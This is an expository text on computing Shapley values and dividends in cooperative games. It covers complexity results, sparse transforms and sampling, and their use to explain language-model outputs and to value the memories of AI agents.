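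The Shapley value can be hard to compute even when a short formula gives the worth of every coalition. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. Suppose n players have 2K votes in total, and we add a player with one vote and set the quota at K + 1. The new player changes a coalition's worth only when the coalition it joins has exactly K votes. Its Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the other players can be split into two groups with equal votes. Deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in all cases.

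Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that calculating the exact Shapley value of a weighted voting game is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from players having very large numbers of votes. If the quota is moderate, we can build a table that counts coalitions by size and total votes, adding one player at a time. This takes about n²q steps for n players and a quota of q, which is easy for 100 players and a quota of 10,000 but infeasible when the vote counts have 50 digits.

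### Games with a short description

Deng and Papadimitriou also described games whose Shapley value is easy to compute. The players are the points of a graph with weighted edges, and a coalition earns the total weight of the edges between its members. Each edge weight is the dividend of the pair it connects, and all other dividends are 0. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally between the pair, so each player gets half the total weight of their edges. For a thousand players, the calculation needs at most 499,500 edge weights, which is manageable, rather than an unmanageable 2¹⁰⁰⁰ worths.

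Even when the Shapley value is easy to compute, it can be hard to tell whether it is in the core. The Shapley value gives the members of a coalition S all the edge weights inside S and half of those that cross its boundary. It is therefore in the core exactly when no coalition has a boundary with a negative total. If the weights have mixed signs, deciding whether such a boundary exists is as hard as the maximum-cut problem, another NP-complete problem.

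In 2005, Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham proposed marginal contribution nets, which describe a game by a list of rules. Each rule names players who must be present, and possibly players who must be absent, and gives the amount that a coalition earns by satisfying it. A rule without absent players is a multiple of a unanimity game, so its amount is a dividend. Suppose a rule pays w, requires p players and bars m others. A required player earns w by arriving last among the required players and before all the barred ones. A barred player loses w by arriving first among the barred players, after all the required ones. Averaging over the orders of arrival gives

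- (p − 1)! m!/(p + m)! · w to each required player;
- −p! (m − 1)!/(p + m)! · w to each barred player.

For the three firms, we could replace the dividends of AC and ABC with two rules. One pays 6 if A and C are present without B, and the other pays 3 if all three are present. The first rule gives 1 each to the dairy and the haulier and −2 to the bakery, and the second gives 1 to each firm. Adding the shares from the dividends of A, B and AB again gives totals of 11, 6 and 2. Here two rules replace two dividends, which saves nothing, but a single rule that requires one player and bars 30 others replaces 2³⁰ non-zero dividends.

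The Shapley value can also be easy to calculate when a game has many non-zero dividends, if they follow a pattern. In the airport game, which Littlechild and Owen studied in 1973, aircraft share a runway that must be long enough for the largest of them. Suppose three aircraft need runways that cost 6, 10 and 12. All three share the first 6, the two larger ones share the next 4, and the largest pays the last 2, so their totals are 2, 4 and 6. Every group made up of a section's users has a non-zero dividend from that section, but the Shapley value divides the section's cost equally among its users.

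In a product game, a coalition's worth is a product with one factor for each member. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, study the closely related game in which n devices work independently with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a coalition's worth is the probability that at least one of its devices works. All 2ⁿ − 1 dividends are non-zero if the probabilities are, but the integral along the diagonal of the cube becomes simple:

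Shᵢ = pᵢ ∫₀¹ Π (1 − pⱼt) dt, where j runs over the other players.

Two devices with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint worth of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The first gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

Multiplying out the factors takes about n² operations for one player. Wei and Wei then obtain the other players' values from the first, using

Shᵢ = Sh₁ + (pᵢ − p₁)Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ is the integral of the product without players 1 and i. In the example, J₂ is 1, so the second value is 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing one factor out of a polynomial that is already known takes only about n operations, so all n values together still cost only a multiple of n².

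Tensor networks extend this idea to games that are not products. They replace the table of worths with small arrays, typically one or two per player, that multiply together to give any entry. For the committee of ten with a majority of six, we can go through the members in order and keep only the number of votes so far, which has seven relevant values (0 to 5, and 6 or more). Each member's arrays then need only seven rows and seven columns, although 386 of the committee's dividends are non-zero.

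Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use such a network to calculate the n values on the diagonal that determine a player's Shapley value. The amount of computation per player is n times a polynomial in χ, plus n², where χ measures how much information must pass between parts of the network. For most games no small network is exact, so they fit one to a sample of worths. For games whose players are the points of a graph, Heidari and Rabusseau arrange the arrays like the graph. This works well if distant players affect each other mainly through the players between them. On molecular data, as few as 50 worths were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values, where 1 means the two lists are proportional.

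### Finding a few dividends among many

Suppose we know that few dividends are non-zero, but not which ones. If no group of more than three players has a non-zero dividend, we could query the worth of every coalition of up to three players, but for 1,000 players that takes about 167 million queries. Sparse Möbius transforms need far fewer when only, say, 100 of these groups have non-zero dividends. They use ideas from group testing, which began in 1943 when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling soldiers' blood samples so that one test could clear many people of syphilis.

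A coalition's worth is such a pooled test, because it is the sum of all dividends inside the coalition. Take eight players and a single non-zero dividend, 6 for the pair of players 3 and 7. We can find the pair by removing players and checking whether the 6 disappears:

| Players removed | Worth of the rest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | there is a dividend to find |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | the group includes one of these |
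| 1, 2 | 6 | neither belongs to it |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 belongs to it |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | none of these belongs to it |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 7 belongs to it |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 6 | 8 does not |

This search takes seven queries instead of 256. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many dividends. At each split, the algorithm separates the groups that include a tested player from those that do not, and discards any part whose dividends add up to 0. It explores the groups without the tested players first, so that it can subtract the dividends already found from later query results.

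For s non-zero dividends in groups of at most d players, their method needs on the order of sd log(n/d) queries. With n = 1,000, s = 100 and d = 3, this is about 2,500, times a constant. They prove that no deterministic method can reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about log s. Each query depends on earlier answers. A second version can ask its queries in batches, and the number of batches doesn't depend on s, but it needs about d times as many queries.

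Discarding a part because its sum is 0 is safe only if non-zero dividends never cancel. Erginbas and colleagues therefore assume that no selection of the non-zero dividends adds up to 0. Dividends drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy this almost surely, but games with interchangeable players often don't. For example, the service that either of two firms could provide has a dividend of 1 for each firm and −1 for the pair. The dividends of the groups that include the first firm add up to 1 − 1 = 0, so the search would discard those groups and miss two non-zero dividends. Majority voting and shared licences cause the same problem.

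An earlier paper, *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), gives a method that fixes all its queries in advance, so they can run in parallel. The method varies which of a few selected players are present, keeps everyone else in, and queries the worth of each resulting group. Dividends are binned by which of the selected players their group includes, and a small Möbius transform of the queried worths gives the total for each bin. Selecting only the bakery, for example, takes two queries, v(AC) = 12 and v(ABC) = 19. The dividends of groups without the bakery total 12, and those of groups with it total 19 − 12 = 7.

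To find out what is in a bin, the method repeats the queries with another player removed. If a bin contains a single non-zero dividend, its total must either stay the same or fall to 0. When we remove the haulier, the first bin falls from 12 to v(A) = 6, so it must contain more than one dividend (here 6 for A and 6 for AC). Other selections of players group the dividends into different bins. Once a dividend is found alone in one bin, it can be subtracted from the other bins that contain it.

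If there are K non-zero dividends, this takes on the order of Kn queries and Kn² time, or Kt log n queries if no group with a non-zero dividend has more than t members. In a simulation with 1,000 players and 100 non-zero dividends, Kang and colleagues recovered the whole game from about 100,000 queries, or 10⁻²⁹⁴ per cent of its worths.

These guarantees require the non-zero dividends to be at random positions. In the general version, every group is equally likely to have one, so with 1,000 players a typical non-zero dividend belongs to a group of about 500. Real dividends tend to cluster, as AB, AC and ABC do around the dairy. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a method could exploit it. The adaptive search of Erginbas and colleagues does not need random positions.

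### Sampling orders of arrival

If we need only the Shapley values, we can estimate them by drawing orders of arrival at random and averaging each player's marginal contributions. Wei and Wei credit Castro, Gómez and Tejada with the standard 2009 version. It works for any game, and the estimated payoffs always add up to the worth of the grand coalition, because the marginal contributions in each order do.

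Sampling converges slowly. The dairy's contributions in the six orders have a variance of 14, so an average over m random orders has a standard error of √(14/m). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 1,400 orders, and 0.01 takes 140,000. This is pointless for three firms, since there are only six orders to average. But the number of orders needed for a given accuracy depends on how much a player's contributions vary, and not directly on the number of players, so sampling can still be practical when there are too many orders to enumerate.

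Using a game's known structure can help much more than drawing additional samples. In Wei and Wei's example of a product game with 100 players, sampling 100,000 random orders took 40 million operations and left an error of about 0.0008. Their method took 18,000 operations, with errors below 0.0000004.

Whether it is better to sample orders of arrival or use a sparse transform depends on the game. With 1,000 players, each order requires 1,000 new worths, so 2,500 queries would cover only two and a half orders. A sparse transform might need a few times 2,500 queries to find 100 dividends exactly, but every interaction index can also be computed from those dividends. In the committee of ten, however, more than a third of the dividends are non-zero and many of them cancel, while sampling orders works without difficulty.

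### Errors in the worths

Suppose every worth contains an independent error with variance σ². The weights in a dividend are all 1 or −1, and changing the sign of an error does not change its variance. The variances therefore add up, so the dividend of a group of s players has variance 2ˢσ². This is 2σ² for A, 4σ² for AB and 8σ² for ABC.

The dairy's Shapley value averages four marginal contributions with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Each contribution is a difference of two worths, and no worth appears twice, so the variance is

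2σ²(1/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/9) = 5σ²/9.

v(∅) is 0 by definition and so has no error, which reduces the variance to 7σ² for ABC and 4σ²/9 for the dairy's Shapley value.

The Shapley value is accurate even though it is a sum of shares of inaccurate dividends, because the errors in the dividends are not independent and partly cancel. If v(A) is too high by e, then a(A) and a(ABC) are too high by e, while a(AB) and a(AC) are too low by e. The dairy's payoff is then too high by e − e/2 − e/2 + e/3 = e/3. If the errors in the dividends were independent, the variance of the payoff would be 44σ²/9, almost nine times as large.

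The gap widens quickly as players are added. For a player in a game with n players, the variance of the Shapley value is 2σ²/n² times the sum of 1/binom(n − 1, t) over t from 0 to n − 1. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over all the worths, so its variance is even smaller, at σ²/2ⁿ⁻². In multiples of σ², counting an error in v(∅), the variances are:

| Quantity | 3 players | 10 players |
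|---|---|---|
| Dividend of the grand coalition | 8 | 1,024 |
| Dividend of a pair | 4 | 4 |
| Banzhaf interaction of a pair | 2 | 0.016 |
| Shapley value of a player | 0.56 | 0.046 |
| Banzhaf value of a player | 0.5 | 0.004 |

To reduce the variance of the ten-player dividend to σ², we would have to average 1,024 measurements of each of the 1,024 worths, which is more than a million measurements in total.

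Systematic errors call for a worst-case bound instead. If every worth may be wrong by up to ε, the dividend of a coalition of s players may be wrong by up to 2ˢε. Heidari and colleagues show that a Shapley value can be wrong by at most 2ε, and a Shapley interaction index for k players by at most 2ᵏε, however many players there are. So if one of their tensor networks fits every worth to within ε, it also gives Shapley values to within 2ε. Some errors hardly spread. If the dairy's accountant overstates its profit by the same amount in every coalition it joins, only a(A) is wrong.

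The three firms' profits are given in whole millions. If they were rounded, each of the seven worths may be off by up to 0.5, and a(ABC) by up to 3.5. Since the size of a(ABC) is 3, its sign could be wrong. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the standard deviation of a(ABC) is only about 0.76, so the dividend is still very likely to be negative. The dairy's Shapley value of 11 has a standard deviation of about 0.19.

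Noise also makes sparse methods harder to use, because a part of the game without dividends no longer has a total of exactly 0. Erginbas and colleagues leave this case open. Kang and colleagues have a version that tolerates noise, but they assume the error has the same variance in every bin. If the errors are in the worths, the error in a bin for groups that include j of the selected players has variance 2ʲσ², so bins for groups with more of the selected players are noisier.

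Large groups can therefore seem to interact when they don't. Suppose ten firms have no effect on one another, and each measured worth has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true dividend of all ten is 0, but the calculated one has a standard deviation of about 3.2.

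## What does the method show about machine-learned models?

Researchers use coalitional games to explain individual outputs of machine-learned models. The players are the features of one input, such as the words of a text, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. To find v(S), we keep the features in S, replace the rest, for example with a placeholder word, and run the model once. The output has to be a single number, such as the log-odds of a class or the log-probability of the model's original answer. The output with every feature replaced is rarely 0, so we subtract it from every output to get v(∅) = 0.

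Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose that a model scores how positive the sentence is, and that only "never" and "fails" are players, while the other words stay in place. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Words kept | Neither | "never" | "fails" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
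| Worth | 0 | −2 | −3 | 2 |
| Dividend | 0 | −2 | −3 | 7 |

Each word on its own makes the sentence more negative, but the phrase has a dividend of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Splitting this dividend equally between the words gives "never" a Shapley value of 1.5 and "fails" one of 0.5. Both words look mildly positive from their Shapley values, and the double negative is visible only in the dividends. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, where methods that score single words rated both words as positive.

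Whether two words interact also depends on the scale of the output. If each word adds 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, they do not interact on that scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, so the pair has a dividend of −0.28 on the probability scale.

### Do trained networks have few large dividends?

Ten words have 1,024 dividends, too many to read as an explanation unless most are negligible. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) argued that most dividends are usually negligible in well-trained networks. They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, with ten words from each sentence as players. They counted a dividend as large if its size was at least 5% of the largest one's. OPT-1.3B averaged 29 large dividends per sentence,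 LLaMA-7B averaged 51, and Aquila-7B averaged 30.

Ren and colleagues also proved an upper bound on this number under three conditions:

- groups above a certain size have no dividends;
- the average output rises with the number of words kept;
- the average output with m′ words is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m words, for some constant p, so it does not collapse when words disappear.

In the experiments, the limit on group size excluded only the group of all ten words, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The resulting bounds averaged 198, 293 and 184, well above the actual counts. The bounds become much weaker if positive and negative dividends nearly cancel. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences broke the condition that the average output must rise. These sentences had more large dividends than the others, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible.

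Small dividends can matter even when few dividends are large. In the committee of ten with a majority of six, the largest dividend is 126, so the 5% threshold is 6.3. Only 56 dividends pass it, about as many as in the language models. But if we drop the others, a group of eight appears to be worth 21 instead of 1. The committee violates the conditions of the proof, but the count alone does not show this. A better test is to check whether the large terms reproduce the model's outputs.

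Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, ran this test on newer language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on image and 3D-shape classifiers. They used nine or ten features per input. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs for all masks with an R² of 0.997. R² is the share of the variance in the outputs that an approximation explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for an approximation no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one.

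Zhang and colleagues count OR effects as well as dividends. A dividend is an AND effect, which applies only if every member of a group is present, while an OR effect applies if at least one member is present. Ren and colleagues had already noted that OR relationships produce many dividends. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognise the sky, for example, all 1,023 groups of patches have a dividend of 1 or −1, but a single OR effect describes the rule. Allowing both kinds gives ten features 2,048 possible effects but only 1,024 outputs, so many different lists of effects fit the outputs exactly, and researchers can search for a short one. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that interactions chosen this way were sparser than the original dividends. The result for 100 effects is therefore good evidence that the outputs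 have a short description, but weaker evidence that they have few large dividends.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which effects carry over to new data by training a second network with the same design on the test data and checking which of the first network's effects reappeared. More than 70% of the total effect reappeared for single features, but only 33% did for groups of six. Interactions in large groups thus seem more likely to be peculiar to the training data.

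Most of this evidence comes from one research group in Shanghai. Sparsity is also not guaranteed. Ren and colleagues list exceptions, including networks that judge whether a count is odd or even, and outputs with random noise. Calculating the dividends of large groups amplifies that noise.

### Texts with hundreds of words

Ten players are too few for a film review or a set of documents. SPEX, the algorithm of Kang and colleagues, handles inputs with more than 1,000 features. They report that the earlier sparse Möbius transform fails in practice because dividends amplify noise. SPEX instead looks for large Fourier coefficients F(T), which equal the Banzhaf interaction indices up to scale and sign. The dividends follow from

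a(S) = (−2)ˢ Σ F(T), over all T ⊇ S,

where s is the size of S. In the three-firm game, F(AB) = 1.125 and F(ABC) = 0.375, so a(AB) = 4 × 1.5 = 6, as before.

Like the earlier transform, SPEX sorts the coefficients into bins and looks for bins that contain only one large coefficient. To identify the group behind that coefficient, it switches certain words in every mask from kept to masked or from masked to kept. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. Repeating this with different sets of words produces a pattern of signs that identifies the group. SPEX chooses these sets using an error-correcting code. With the settings in the experiments, the code is certain to identify a group if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

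Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies sentiment, and on two question-answering tasks with Llama-3.2-3B. They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per input and compared the results with those of LIME, which fits a linear model, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
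| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions about one passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

SPEX used between 16,128 and about 43,000 queries per input. For texts of up to 14 words, that is more than the number of possible masks, so the perfect score in the first row is expected. The result for the long reviews is more impressive, because an average of 82 coefficients explained 71% of the variance. SPEX explained less of the variance on the question-answering tasks. SHAP's Shapley values can be correct despite its negative scores, because they have to add up to the output for the full text, not predict outputs for random masks.

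SPEX's advantage over other interaction methods is its ability to handle long inputs, more than its accuracy. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, a fit that included every group of up to three words scored 0.98, and SPEX scored 0.97. With 1,000 words, such a fit would have too many terms to be practical.

One case study tested an explanation by changing the input. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and added that pulling the lever might strain someone who hadn't stretched. The right answer is then not to pull the lever, but Llama-3.2-3B gave that answer only 11.8% of the time. According to SPEX, many words in the sentence about stretching pushed the model towards the wrong answer, even though that sentence is another reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy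 rose to 20.8%. The explanation correctly predicted a surprising effect, though this is a single example.

Tens of thousands of queries to a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many. It relies on the finding that when a group has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-caption task, more than 80% of the groups obtained by removing one member from a top group were also among the top groups. Decision trees capture such nested groups well, because each branch tests one feature after another. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks, trains a collection of trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the faithfulness of the full collection of trees.

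On four datasets with roughly 60 to 512 features per input, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit. For a 256-word review, its query budget was 4,096 to 16,384. ProxySPEX does poorly when large groups interact but their subgroups don't, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with randomly chosen groups of five. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, again found few large interactions in language models. It recommends SPEX and ProxySPEX for long inputs because exact extraction still takes a lot of computation.

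### What replaces a missing feature?

A haulier can stay out of a deal, but a model with two inputs always needs a value for each, so the dividends depend on what we put in place of a missing feature. One example, from Il Idrissi and colleagues, is the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, in which both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and we want to explain the output of 5 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

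The simplest option is to replace a missing feature with its mean. Heidari and colleagues describe two others, which average the model's output over values of the missing feature from the data. The interventional version draws those values from all cases, while the observational version draws them only from cases that have the same values for the features we keep.

| Replacement | Dividend of x₁ | Dividend of x₂ | Dividend of the pair | Shapley values |
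|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Interventional | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 and 1.75 |
| Observational | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 and 0.75 |

The pair's dividend also changes sign, becoming negative in the observational version. There, x₁ = 2 makes a high x₂ likely, so the average output given x₁ alone is already 5, and learning x₂ as well doesn't change it. The negative dividend reflects this overlap in information, although the product in the model's formula contributes positively.

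Il Idrissi and colleagues favour an averaging method that accounts for the correlation but still gives Shapley values of 3 and 2, each being the feature's own term plus half the product. Heidari and Rabusseau treat the replacement as a modelling decision that defines the game. In their view, choosing a different replacement means asking a different question, just as choosing between the dividend and the co-Möbius value of two firms does. This defence of the method is reasonable, but anyone who reports an interaction must then specify the replacement.

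Replacement causes a further problem when the altered input is unlike anything the model learned from. R² doesn't reveal this problem, because it is computed on test inputs that are just as unusual. A random mask of a 1,000-word review almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words, so a high R² mainly shows that the fit matches the model on half-erased reviews. Tests that start from the full text are more informative. When Butler and colleagues removed the features that ProxySPEX rated most influential, the output changed over 20% more than when they removed those chosen by a linear fit.

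Another solution is to choose players that can really be absent. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes interactions among training examples and among a model's internal components as well as among input features. In one of Butler and colleagues' experiments, the players were 50,000 training images. The worths came from 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images, so every network received complete images. ProxySPEX identified near-duplicate images whose joint influence was less than the sum of their separate influences. The drawback is that each worth requires training a new network.

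### From outputs to mechanisms

Dividends depend only on a model's outputs. Two programs that always give the same outputs have the same dividends, even if one multiplies numbers and the other looks up the answers in a table. So even with perfect faithfulness on every mask, we could not learn from the dividends how a model works inside. Butler and colleagues accept this, and see ProxySPEX as a way to find out which combinations of inputs matter before using other methods to investigate how the model uses them.

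Different models share many interactions on the same input, and Zhang and colleagues suggest on this basis that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons. But models that perform the same task well will tend to respond to words in similar ways, whatever their internal workings, so we would expect them to share interactions whether or not interactions are more fundamental.

One way to get closer to the mechanism is to treat the model's parts as players. Butler and colleagues did this with the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads are the components that pass information between words. The worth of a set of heads was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with the other heads in those layers switched off. After 5,000 tests, they used ProxySPEX to decide which heads to keep, and the reduced models did better on new questions than those chosen with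 a linear fit. This identifies heads that matter together, but not what they compute. A more radical solution is to design the network around dividends, as in *HarsanyiNet* (2023), whose architecture limits the number of dividends the network can encode.

### Equal shares between features

Researchers often summarise the dividends with Shapley values, which split each dividend equally among the features in its group, although the Harsanyi set also allows unequal splits. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the usual axioms justify the split but not the choice of game. In one of their examples, a model adds x₁ and x₂ and ignores x₃, which is correlated with x₁. A group's worth is the share of the output's variance that its features can predict. With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley values are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, so the unused feature gets a fifth of the credit. A rule that shares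 the credit in proportion to marginal contributions instead gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

There is reason to give x₃ the 0.20 if the question is which features can predict the output, but not if it is which features the model uses. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of game more important than the choice of split, since no split can make up for an unsuitable game. Anyone who objects to equal shares can also report the dividends themselves, if there are few enough to read.

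### Coalitions that nobody chose

SPEX and ProxySPEX choose which coalitions to test. In practice, we may have only a record of coalitions that formed for other reasons. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) studies AI agents that store memories and retrieve a few of them for each task. The players are the memories, and the worth of a set is the agent's average success rate when it retrieves that set. Many agents always retrieve the k most relevant memories, so every set in the record has the same size. Behnam proves that such a record, however long, does not determine the Shapley value of any memory.

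Suppose there are four memories that do not interact, and the agent always retrieves two. Here are two possible sets of values:

| | Success rate without memories | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 | Memory 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both versions predict the same success rate for every pair, for example 0.65 for memories 1 and 2 and 0.40 for memories 3 and 4. Memory 4 is useless in version 1 but not in version 2, and testing more pairs cannot show which version is right. Retrieving memory 4 alone would show this, because the success rate would be 0.30 in version 1 and 0.20 in version 2.

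The general proof uses the same idea. If we add an amount s to the dividend of each individual memory and subtract ks from the success rate without memories, the worth of every set of k memories stays the same, but every Shapley value rises by s. This is true whatever the dividends of larger groups are. In the three-firm game, this particular change is impossible because v(∅) is 0 by definition, but an agent's success rate without memories is usually unknown.

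Varying the number of memories helps, but more set sizes are needed when memories can interact. If groups of up to d memories can have dividends, the record must include at least d + 1 different set sizes to determine them all. If two memories always appear together and do not interact, the record can determine at most the sum of their values. If each question has its own memories and the agent answers it only once, the record determines the value of at most one memory per question, even without interactions.

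Ordinary regression does not reveal any of this, because it returns a number for every memory, whether or not the data determine it. Behnam examined 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of any memory. The paper's method, LEDGER, first checks which values the record determines, then estimates those and reports the rest as undetermined. It also varies the number of memories retrieved and includes relevant ones that the agent has rarely used. On a version of the HotpotQA benchmark in which all questions share one store of memories, this raised the proportion of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%. The agent's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that benchmark and rose by 2.7 on another, LoCoMo.
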